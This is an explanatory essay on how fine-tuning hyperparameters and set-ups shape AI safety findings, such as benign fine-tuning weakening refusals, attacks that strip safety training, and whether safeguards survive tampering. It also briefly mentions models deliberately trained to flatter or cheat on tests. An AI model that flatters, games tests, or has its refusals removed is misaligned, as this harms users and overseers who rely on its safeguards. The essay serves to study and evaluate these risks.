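# Do fine-tuning results depend on the chosen hyperparameters, and is the set-up representative of practice?

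## What does a fine-tuning experiment leave to choice, and what kinds of claim can it support?

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first pretrain a model on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which teaches it to predict how a text continues. They then post-train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. A company can then fine-tune the model for its own customer service on a few thousand examples of that task.

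Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so AI safety researchers study it. Some fine-tune models on harmful data to show that an attacker could remove the safety training. Others design safeguards meant to withstand such attacks, or look for accidental damage after benign fine-tuning, where the data has no harmful content or purpose. All of them must choose training settings before running an experiment, and many papers report results for only one set of choices. It is then unclear whether the findings would hold with other settings, and whether the chosen settings resemble those people use outside the laboratory.

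### The loss

A fine-tuning dataset consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the answer that the model should learn to give. The model's weights $\theta$ are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss averages the negative logarithm of the probabilities that it gives to the correct ones:

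$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the total number of answer tokens in the dataset. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same objective for fine-tuning, apart from the sign and the division by $T$. A correct token adds about 0.11 nats to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 nats if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01.

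Training loss is this quantity on the examples that the model trains on, and validation loss is the same quantity on examples that the experimenter holds back. When a model memorises its training examples, its training loss falls but its validation loss eventually rises, which practitioners call overfitting. Neither loss measures safety directly, because a dataset of customer-service dialogues, for example, may contain no harmful requests.

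### The choices in a configuration

A hyperparameter is a training setting that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameters and implementation choices for a fine-tuning run. Most hyperparameters alter some part of a single line of arithmetic, which the training software repeats at every step $k$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla L_{B_k}(\theta_k)$$

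The software takes a small batch of examples $B_k$, computes the gradient $\nabla L$ (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest), and moves the weights the opposite way.

The learning rate $\eta_k$ scales the length of each step. The model hardly changes if the rate is very low, but if it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss can rise. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) varied the learning rate and batch size across nine models and four commercial datasets, with 1,008 planned runs. In 38 of them, validation loss ended no lower than before fine-tuning, and all 38 used the highest learning rate tested.

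The learning rate can change during a run. Warmup raises it from near zero to its peak over the first steps, which keeps early updates small while gradients may still be large. Decay then lowers it, often along half a cosine wave, so that the last updates are small too. The effect of a schedule depends on the peak rate. When O'Neill and colleagues compared a constant rate with cosine decay, the constant rate did slightly better at $10^{-4}$, and cosine decay did better in all six comparisons at $10^{-3}$. At $3 \times 10^{-3}$, the constant runs finished with losses between 1.7 and 5.0 nats above those of their own best checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). An experiment that compared schedules at only one of these three rates would have reached a different conclusion at each.

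Batch size is the number of examples in $B_k$. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but it also means fewer steps, since one epoch is one pass through the data. For 5,000 examples and one epoch, a batch size of 8 gives

$$5000 / 8 = 625 \text{ steps},$$

and a batch size of 64 gives $5000/64 \approx 78.1$, which is 78 full batches with eight examples left over (79 steps, or 78 if the software drops the remainder). So two runs on the same data at the same learning rate can differ eightfold in the number of updates. Warmup makes this worse. A warmup of 100 steps takes up 16% of the longer run, whereas the shorter run ends before its warmup does and never reaches the learning rate that a paper would report for it. Further epochs multiply the steps and also show the model the same examples again, which invites memorisation; in the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues validation loss was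 lowest at about two epochs.

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. The simplest is gradient descent, the line of arithmetic above. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, and shrinks the weights a little at every step. A newer optimiser, Muon, treats each matrix of weights as a whole. In full fine-tuning of one model, O'Neill and colleagues found that Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, so using the same learning rate with two optimisers does not mean changing the weights by the same amount.

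Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the matrix after fine-tuning is

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so that the model begins exactly as it was. The saving is large. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16,777,216 entries, and at rank 16 the two added matrices together have 131,072, less than 1% of that. The price is a restriction: the change to $W$ can have a rank of at most $r$.

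LoRA also requires choosing the rank $r$, the scaling constant $\alpha$, and which of the model's matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, while O'Neill and colleagues adapted all the linear layers. LoRA multiplies the whole update by $\alpha/r$, which for $\alpha = 32$ is 4 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 64. Hu and colleagues point out that, with a suitable initialisation, tuning $\alpha$ under the Adam optimiser is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. A paper that reports the learning rate but not $\alpha$ therefore doesn't specify the size of its updates. Learning rates also don't carry over between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, the best rate for LoRA, $10^{-3}$, was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

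The choice of method may sometimes decide whether there is a finding at all. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs that have no visible connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this effect, in its title, to the LoRA adapter. The original experiments on open-weight models used LoRA at rank 8.

Two smaller choices remain, the loss mask and the seed. The mask determines which tokens count in the sum. The formula above counts only the answer; without a mask, the model also learns to predict the users' prompts. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of $A$, so two runs that differ only in seed end at different weights.

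Even a careful list of settings may not determine a result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) list the dataset, learning rate, schedule, optimiser, number of steps, batch size, and choice of full or adapter training for each of their runs on one safeguard. Their results still changed when they used a different seed, or when they switched training software under identical hyperparameters. For one of the safeguards, the two programs also differed slightly in their loss masking. The definition of a configuration therefore has to include implementation choices.

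### External validity

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. The concept comes from social science methodology. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, apply it to inferences about whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and measurements. In a fine-tuning study, models take the place of persons, the treatment is the dataset and the configuration, and the measurement is a set of test prompts and the judge that scores the answers.

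They observe that experiments usually test one particular version of a treatment, not a sample of all possible versions. In one of their examples, from cancer research, a Boston team reported in the late 1990s that the drug Endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drug from the Boston laboratory, until they travelled there to learn how to store, handle and inject it. The effect was real, but it depended on details whose importance the original team had not fully understood. A fine-tuning result can likewise depend on hyperparameters that go unreported.

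According to Shadish and colleagues, conditions that reverse the direction of an effect usually matter more than those that change its size. If a lower learning rate halves the damage that a dataset does to a model's refusals, the warning to practitioners still holds in a weaker form, but if it turns the damage into improvement, the warning is wrong for everyone who uses the lower rate.

Recent work on AI evaluation has adopted the concept. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with trials on human participants, recommends treating a single study as evidence about a specific configuration rather than about the effects of AI in general. "Configuration" here includes the population, the task and the AI system, not only training settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts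 a framework for judging validity relative to a stated claim. That approach seems right for fine-tuning too, because a result from one configuration can strongly support one claim and barely support another.

### Three kinds of claim

For a fixed model and dataset, let $R(c)$ be the outcome of fine-tuning under configuration $c$, which includes the random seed. $R$ might be the share of harmful requests that the model answers after fine-tuning. In studies of attacks, it is usually the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The outcome counts as a safety failure when $R(c)$ is above a threshold $\tau$.

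A possibility claim holds that the behaviour can occur:

$$R(c) \geq \tau \quad \text{for at least one } c.$$

One configuration, however unusual, is enough to show that an effect can occur if the measurement is sound. Such a claim is valuable in its own right. Shadish and colleagues note that scientists sometimes want only to demonstrate that an effect is possible and to understand its mechanism, without expecting it to be common.

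An average-case claim is about what happens to real users. If $w(c)$ is the share of real fine-tuning runs that use configuration $c$, the relevant quantity is

$$\bar{R} = \sum_c w(c)\,R(c).$$

On this measure, the behaviour is usual if $\bar{R}$ is high. A few runs with very high $R(c)$ can raise the average, so it is useful to report the share of runs in which $R(c)$ exceeds $\tau$ as well. Both measures depend on $w$, which must be estimated from evidence about what practitioners choose because experiments on models can't supply it.

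A worst-case claim holds that no attacker within a budget can cause the behaviour:

$$\max_{c \,\in\, C_b} R(c) < \tau,$$

where $C_b$ is the set of configurations that the attacker can afford under budget $b$. This is the denial of a possibility claim restricted to $C_b$, and the burden of proof is lopsided. A single successful configuration refutes it. A hundred unsuccessful ones do not establish it unless they exhaust the set or there is some reason to think that the untried ones behave alike, because the highest value that a search has found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

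An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a laboratory fully fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service dialogues, using four configurations that anyone with a rented graphics processor could afford, and a survey has found how often practitioners use each. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 1% of harmful requests, and the laboratory counts a rate of 50% as a failure.

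| Configuration | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Share of real users' runs | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 1 | 45% | 1% |
| B | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | 3 | 35% | 3% |
| C | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 16 | 3 | 18% | 6% |
| D | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 8 | 5 | 2% | 62% |

Configuration D shows that harmless data can break this model's refusals, which is the possibility claim. The average-case claim that such data usually breaks them is false. The weighted average is $0.45 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 3 + 0.18 \times 6 + 0.02 \times 62 \approx 3.8\%$, and only 2% of runs pass the 50% mark. The worst-case claim that nobody on this budget can break them is also false, although three of the four configurations are consistent with it. The unweighted mean of the last column, 18%, can't be used to test any of these claims because it gives D as much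 weight as A.

A laboratory that had run only D would have had a striking result but could not have told how rare it was, and one that had run only A might have reported that the model was robust. Even without D in the table, the worst-case claim would be poorly supported, because it would rest on three configurations out of a very large number.

Papers that present attacks usually make possibility claims. This is reasonable when the attacker controls the training, since the attacker can search for settings that work. But in some attacks the attacker only prepares a model or a dataset, and the harmful behaviour appears after an unsuspecting user fine-tunes. The user then picks $c$, so the danger depends on $w$ even if the paper makes a possibility claim.

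Safeguard papers usually make worst-case claims within limits, which they state more or less clearly. Qi and colleagues compare this with the certification of residential safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating is useful because it includes those limits. One safeguard they examined was claimed to resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after tests against 28 simulated adversaries.

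Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) search explicitly over configurations in *TamperBench*, a benchmark of how well models resist such tampering. For each pairing of a model with an attack, they try 40 configurations and keep the most harmful one in which the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They also report an average across the malicious attacks, which they interpret as an indication of how much searching an attacker might need. The weights in this average do not come from practice, so it differs from $\bar{R}$. The suite also includes benign fine-tuning, for which the same selection finds the most harmful accidental result among the configurations tried. That result may be far from the typical one.

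Studies of accidental harm usually need an average-case claim, because they warn ordinary developers about routine work. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the same facts should be summarized differently for accidents and attacks. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time, so it makes sense to estimate probabilities for accidents but look for the worst case when studying attacks.

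The choice of configuration has had the least justification in this literature. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, describe the settings of earlier studies as limited and seemingly random. The experiments for SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two highly cited methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, differed in the layers trained, the rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that practitioners typically pick hyperparameters by performance on a validation set. A study that picks them in some other way may still show that accidental harm is possible, but its settings come from a different distribution than those of the practitioners its warning is about.

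## How do people fine-tune models in practice?

Some people fine-tune with their software's default hyperparameters. Others copy a recipe published by a laboratory or library, or try several settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. With LoRA, these habits can lead to learning rates that differ by a factor of 50 on the same model and data, so a study's set-up can represent one habit well and be far from another.

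### Defaults

Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, also maintains widely used software for training them. According to its *Transformers documentation*, the company's general-purpose trainer defaults to a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, three epochs, a batch of eight examples per device, linear decay without warmup, and AdamW. TRL, the company's post-training library, has its own trainer for fine-tuning on example answers. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, that trainer's default learning rate in version 1.12.0 is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the other defaults are the same.

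Users who keep every default setting can still get different configurations. With 5,000 examples and three epochs, training takes 1,875 updates on one graphics processor but 237 on eight, because the total batch size rises from 8 to 64. The format of the data file also determines which tokens count towards the loss. TRL computes the loss only on the answers if the file separates prompts from completions, but on every token, including the users' messages, if the file contains whole conversations.

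Some defaults are unusable for some data. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example. In the support dataset that O'Neill and colleagues used, the answer comes after a prompt that averages about 5,500 tokens, so this limit would usually remove the answer. Both trainers also leave evaluation off, so a user who changes nothing has no validation loss to use when choosing settings.

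TRL uses another library, PEFT, for LoRA. In Hugging Face's documentation for PEFT (version 0.20.0), the defaults are rank 8, $\alpha = 8$, and adapters on only the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The learning rate comes from TRL's trainer. Hugging Face recommends about $10^{-4}$ for adapters, but the LoRA example on the same page doesn't set a rate, so anyone who copies it trains at the trainer's default of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a fifth of the recommended rate.

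Users of commercial services may know even less about their settings. OpenAI has customers set a learning-rate multiplier rather than the learning rate itself, and its batch size defaults to "auto". In Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the multiplier, batch size and number of epochs all default to "auto". In *Learning Rate Multiplier Values*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer could not find out what multiplier "auto" had given for a particular job. Another replied that it was not always 1, and might be 2 or 0.2 depending on the model and the training file. A forum reply is weak evidence, but it illustrates a real difficulty for researchers. If they leave everything on "auto", they get the same settings as a customer with the same data, but they may be unable to report the values or use them again on an open-weight model.

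Beginners may keep the defaults. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells learners that they need to supply only an output folder, and that the remaining defaults "should work pretty well for a basic fine-tuning". However, the lesson covers training a text classifier, not a chatbot.

### Published recipes

A prominent recipe for LoRA comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The company's researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and a fit across 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8. The best rate depended much less on rank, changing by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

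For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, they suggest a ratio nearer 15, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes in $A$ barely affect the model at first, so an adapter learns more slowly early on. A short run needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

The recipe conflicts with PEFT's defaults over which layers to adapt. Thinking Machines Lab recommends adapting all of them, especially the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's parameters. Rank-256 adapters on the attention layers alone performed worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers, even though they had about as many trainable parameters (0.25 billion versus 0.24 billion). A safety study that adapts only the attention layers may therefore follow the default and still train a weaker adapter than a well-informed practitioner would.

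Recipes also differ from one another. Thinking Machines Lab kept $\alpha$ at 32 throughout and could not improve on it, but notes that the fine-tuning library Unsloth recommends higher values at high ranks. A recipe can spread into the software people use. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results in TRL, so TRL now has both its own defaults and instructions for a rather different set-up.

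Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in these results. Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *ThinkyMachines* that the lab announced its first product, Tinker, a service for training LoRA adapters, in the same week. Such a product benefits most from the finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. The finding about the best learning rate has less obvious commercial value.

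### Settings tuned on validation data

The sweep by O'Neill and colleagues comes closer to commercial work, because its four datasets (security, leasing, support and docs) come from customers' production tasks. The researchers used six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Every run took one pass through 5,000 examples with cosine decay. For LoRA they planned five learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$ and four batch sizes, and for full fine-tuning four rates from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and two batch sizes:

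$$9 \times 4 \times (5 \times 4 + 4 \times 2) = 1{,}008 \text{ runs}.$$

They ranked the runs by validation loss, which agreed fairly well with the customers' own quality measures when the model, dataset and method stayed fixed. The best LoRA learning rate was about $10^{-3}$ at every model size, while full fine-tuning did best near $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Using $10^{-3}$ for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each combination separately. That rate was also the best of those tested in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only part of its weights for each token.

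These optima are imprecise because neighbouring learning rates on the grid differ by a factor of about three. The true optimum for LoRA could be anywhere from roughly $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$. This could explain the apparent conflict with Thinking Machines Lab, whose ratio between the optimal rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning is 10 rather than 33. If the true optimum is at the low end of its interval for LoRA and at the high end for full fine-tuning, the ratio in the sweep could be as low as 10. O'Neill and colleagues consider the ratio poorly determined and trust the predicted LoRA rate more.

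Batch size has no comparable best value. In a single epoch, smaller batches reached a lower loss in about the same total training time. Larger batches need more memory, so hardware often limits batch size. The best learning rate barely changed with batch size. It rose by about 17% with each doubling of batch size in the smaller Qwen models and did not rise in the Llama models.

Rank had small effects too. With $\alpha = 32$, rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 32 was at most 0.003 nats worse. Rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats, if at all. At rank 64, both $\alpha = 16$ and $\alpha = 64$ did slightly worse than $\alpha = 32$. These comparisons cover only two models and two datasets, all at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. Another rank or $\alpha$ might do better at a learning rate chosen for it.

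O'Neill and colleagues work for Baseten, a company that sells services for running and training models, so they too have an interest in showing that fine-tuning is predictable. They report that full fine-tuning had a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but also that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement.

The data is a more serious limitation, because it is probably cleaner than most companies' datasets. A model drafted each training answer and revised it until it passed an evaluation that the company had built with the customer. A high learning rate may work less well when the training answers contain contradictions or mistakes. The sweep is therefore good evidence of which settings careful tuning would lead to on clean data, but not of what a typical customer would have chosen without help.

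### How safety papers compare

LoRA studies in AI safety often use learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. These are 10 to 100 times lower than the best rate in the Baseten sweep, but the range includes TRL's default and the rate Hugging Face recommends for adapters.

| Standard | Rate for full fine-tuning | Rate for LoRA | Rank | $\alpha$ | Matrices adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, general trainer with PEFT defaults | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 | 8 | query and value |
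| Hugging Face, TRL with PEFT defaults | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ (advice: about $10^{-4}$) | 8 | 8 | query and value |
| Thinking Machines Lab | searched | about 10 times the full rate | 1 to 512 | 32 | all layers recommended |
| O'Neill and colleagues | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 64 | 32 | all linear layers |

For full fine-tuning, the default learning rates are close to the tuned value, so a study that uses $2 \times 10^{-5}$ is hard to criticise as either unusual or badly tuned. For LoRA, the defaults and the tuned value differ. A safety paper that trains adapters at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ is using a learning rate in line with the defaults, but one that is badly tuned when judged by validation loss.

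A poorly tuned run may understate the danger of fine-tuning rather than exaggerate it. A low learning rate changes the model less per step, so the run may understate both what the model learns and what it loses. That would be a cautious choice in a study of the damage fine-tuning causes, but it would make the test too easy in a study of whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning.

Safety researchers may also have good reasons to choose runs by something other than task performance. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used LoRA to create models with known faults, such as flattery and cheating on tests, and then studied how a second round of training changed them. They excluded runs in which the first round had failed to produce the fault, which makes sense because a fault must be present before further training can entrench it. But the remaining runs don't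 show how often ordinary fine-tuning would produce the fault.

### Why reported learning rates are hard to compare

Two LoRA studies with the same learning rate can still differ widely in $\alpha/r$. Consider two adapters of the kind that appear in safety papers, one with rank 1 and $\alpha = 256$, the other with rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$:

$$\frac{256}{1} = 256, \qquad \frac{64}{32} = 2.$$

The first multiplier is 128 times the second, but at equal learning rates the first adapter does not change the model 128 times as fast, because the rank also determines how many terms the multiplier acts on.

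An argument from Thinking Machines Lab shows why. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ simpler products, one for each column $b_i$ of $B$ and the matching row $a_i^\top$ of $A$:

$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top.$$

$B$ starts at zero, and on the first step the Adam optimiser moves each of its entries by about the learning rate $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. Each of the $r$ products then contributes the same expected change, $\eta D$, where $D$ does not depend on the rank. The expected first change to the weight matrix is therefore

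$$\frac{\alpha}{r} \cdot r \cdot \eta D = \alpha \eta D.$$

The rank cancels out, and in the company's experiments, the early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their software ignore the rank. By this measure, the rank-1 adapter starts $256/64 = 4$ times as fast as the rank-32 adapter, not 128 times.

Rank-stabilised LoRA, which PEFT offers as a single on-off option, changes the comparison again. It divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. The multipliers become 256 for rank 1 and $64/\sqrt{32} \approx 11.3$ for rank 32, and the expected first change becomes $\alpha\sqrt{r}\,\eta D$. That gives $256\,\eta D$ for rank 1 and about $362\,\eta D$ for rank 32, so the rank-32 adapter now starts faster. If a paper doesn't report whether this option was on, readers can't tell which of the two adapters started faster.

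The same arithmetic narrows the gap between safety papers and the tuned optimum. In the Baseten sweep, $\alpha\eta$ is $32 \times 10^{-3} = 0.032$ at the best learning rate. For standard LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it is 0.00064 for the rank-32 adapter and 0.00256 for the rank-1 adapter. These expected first updates are 50 and 12.5 times smaller than in the sweep, while the learning rate is 100 times smaller. The arithmetic widens the gap for TRL with PEFT's defaults, where $\alpha\eta$ is $8 \times 2 \times 10^{-5} = 0.00016$. This is 200 times smaller than in the sweep, although the learning rate is only 50 times smaller.

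These figures assume the same model, adapted matrices and starting values, and they apply only to the first steps. Later, updates to $A$ begin to have an effect, and a low rank limits what the adapter can learn. The figures are still a better basis for comparison than the learning rate or $\alpha/r$ alone.

### What users actually choose

Defaults and recipes show what is available to practitioners, but not how many use each. Informed observers describe ordinary practice differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe selection by validation performance, whereas O'Neill and colleagues write that most decisions are still heuristic, with people inheriting defaults from pretraining, borrowing rules tuned on another model, or running a quick search for each job. O'Neill and colleagues deal with customers and are well placed to know, but they give no figures for how common each habit is.

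Their own results suggest why people might keep using a poor learning rate. Across their LoRA runs, the dataset accounted for 56 to 87% of the variation in final validation loss, and the learning rate for at most 7%. The datasets differed about twentyfold in the length of their answers, which inflates the dataset's share. Even so, someone who compares the final loss with that of an earlier project on different data would have trouble noticing a badly chosen learning rate, and would need a second run on the same data to detect it.

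Public models could supply part of the missing evidence. The configuration file that PEFT saves with an adapter records its rank, $\alpha$ and target matrices, so a count across published adapters would show how common each value is. The file doesn't record the learning rate, which would have to come from model cards or training logs. The count would also miss models that companies fine-tune on private data and never publish. Providers of fine-tuning services could supply better evidence, since they can see the settings of every job they run.

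A course that recommends the defaults, a forum thread and one company's description of its field are weak evidence for the weights $w(c)$, the shares of real runs that use each configuration. They can support a conditional claim, such as "with TRL's defaults, this dataset weakens refusals", but not a claim about what usually happens when people fine-tune.

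## Does harmless fine-tuning weaken safety, or do poor settings?

In 2023, researchers found that chat models comply with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Later work replicated the finding but showed that the size of the increase depends on the learning rate, batch size and data. Some researchers now attribute most of the increase to poor settings.

### The original finding

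*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples, and an older OpenAI model generated Alpaca's roughly 50,000. The researchers first removed safety-related examples, so almost every remaining example shows an assistant doing what the user asks.

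They fully fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's own recipe: AdamW, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a batch size of 128 and one epoch. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, which let them choose only the number of epochs. Both models then answered 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose in every case:

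| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

These settings seem representative of practice, since one set came from the model's developer and the other from the only service that offered the model. The same paper contains the first evidence that settings matter. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and cut the batch size to between 16 and 64, the damage to safety generally grew. They warned against "reckless fine-tuning with improper hyperparameters".

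In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the same 330 requests, averaging grades over three runs, and found a smaller effect for one dataset. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the grade of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.18 to 1.38, compared with 1.05 to 1.79 in the 2023 paper. For Dolly, the grade after fine-tuning was 1.61 in both papers.

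### The case against the settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute the belief that harmless fine-tuning inevitably damages safety. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before updating the weights. This has nearly the same effect as raising the batch size, but works on limited hardware. Configurations that learned more slowly ran for more epochs to compensate.

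The model gave unsafe responses to 83 of 520 harmful prompts (15.96%) with the default settings and to 24 (4.62%) with the best settings. A response counted as unsafe if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, which is a crude test.

Kim and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no search over settings. It keeps a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t,$$

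where $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$ and $m$ is the share of the old average that survives each step. The averaged model gave 2.70% unsafe responses. According to the paper, the average works by retaining the original model's safety knowledge, but the published formula doesn't support this explanation. After $t$ steps the original weights make up a share $m^t$ of the average. For the best value tested, $m = 0.25$, that is less than one millionth after ten steps, and an epoch has hundreds. Even if training resumed from the average at every step, the only effect would be to shorten each step by a quarter. Either the code does something different from the formula or the improvement has another cause.

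The researchers repeated the comparison on two other models and more test sets. One of the test sets, WildJailbreak, contains disguised harmful requests, along with harmless prompts that a model should answer.

| Model, fine-tuned on Dolly | Settings | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, disguised requests | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | default | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48 |
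| | tuned | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76 |
| | averaged | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | default | 63.46% | 83.10% | 88.57 |
| | tuned | 13.27% | 66.70% | 80.00 |
| | averaged | 3.08% | 70.55% | 87.62 |
| Phi-3-3B | default | 49.04% | 79.95% | 82.86 |
| | tuned | 18.27% | 65.65% | 77.62 |
| | averaged | 1.54% | 49.35% | 78.57 |

Tuning the hyperparameters helped in every case, but Qwen and Phi still gave unsafe responses to 13% and 18% of plain requests. It helped much less with disguised requests. That comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure fine-tuning caused. The models with tuned hyperparameters also scored five to nine points lower on harmless prompts, so some of their apparent safety may be a general reluctance to answer.

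The default configuration is a weakness in the argument. Kim and colleagues describe it as the 2023 paper's setting, but they used a batch of eight on each of two processors, or 16 in total, while the benign runs of 2023 used 128. One epoch of Dolly takes about 900 updates with a batch of 16 and about 114 with a batch of 128. The fall from 16% to 5% is therefore an improvement on a harsher configuration than Meta's recipe. It can't show that the 2023 result came from poor settings, because Meta's recipe was already gentler and still produced a rate of 12.1% on Dolly. The 16% and 12.1% rates come from different prompts and scoring, so they don't show which configuration did more damage.

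### Did the gentler runs learn the task?

A model that learns nothing from its fine-tuning data will keep its refusals. To count against the idea of a trade-off, a gentle configuration must also teach the task. If $G(c)$ is the gain on the task under configuration $c$, and $R(c)$ is again the share of harmful requests that the model answers, the relevant quantity is

$$\min_{c\,:\,G(c)\,\geq\,g} R(c),$$

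the least damage among the configurations that achieve at least a gain of $g$. Damage is avoidable if this minimum stays near the original model's rate even for a large $g$.

Kim and colleagues checked performance using MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers a judge model scores out of 10. On Dolly, the default run scored 4.46, the tuned run 4.89 and the averaged model 4.33. On Alpaca, the scores were 4.98, 4.67 and 5.38, in the same order. Performance roughly held by this measure, with some gains and some losses. These changes from the default run are smaller than an inconsistency within the paper, which gives the default Dolly model 4.46 in one table and 3.88 in another.

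MT-Bench is also a poor measure of what a model has learned from these datasets, because ordinary training on them lowers the score. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on all of Alpaca and 3.36 after training on all of Dolly. A run with a learning rate of zero would have kept the best score and all of the refusals, so a model can do well on both measures after learning very little. This concern is greatest for Llama-3.2-1B, because Kim and colleagues tried learning rates for it as low as $2 \times 10^{-8}$, a thousandth of their default. Validation loss on Dolly or Alpaca would have been a more direct check.

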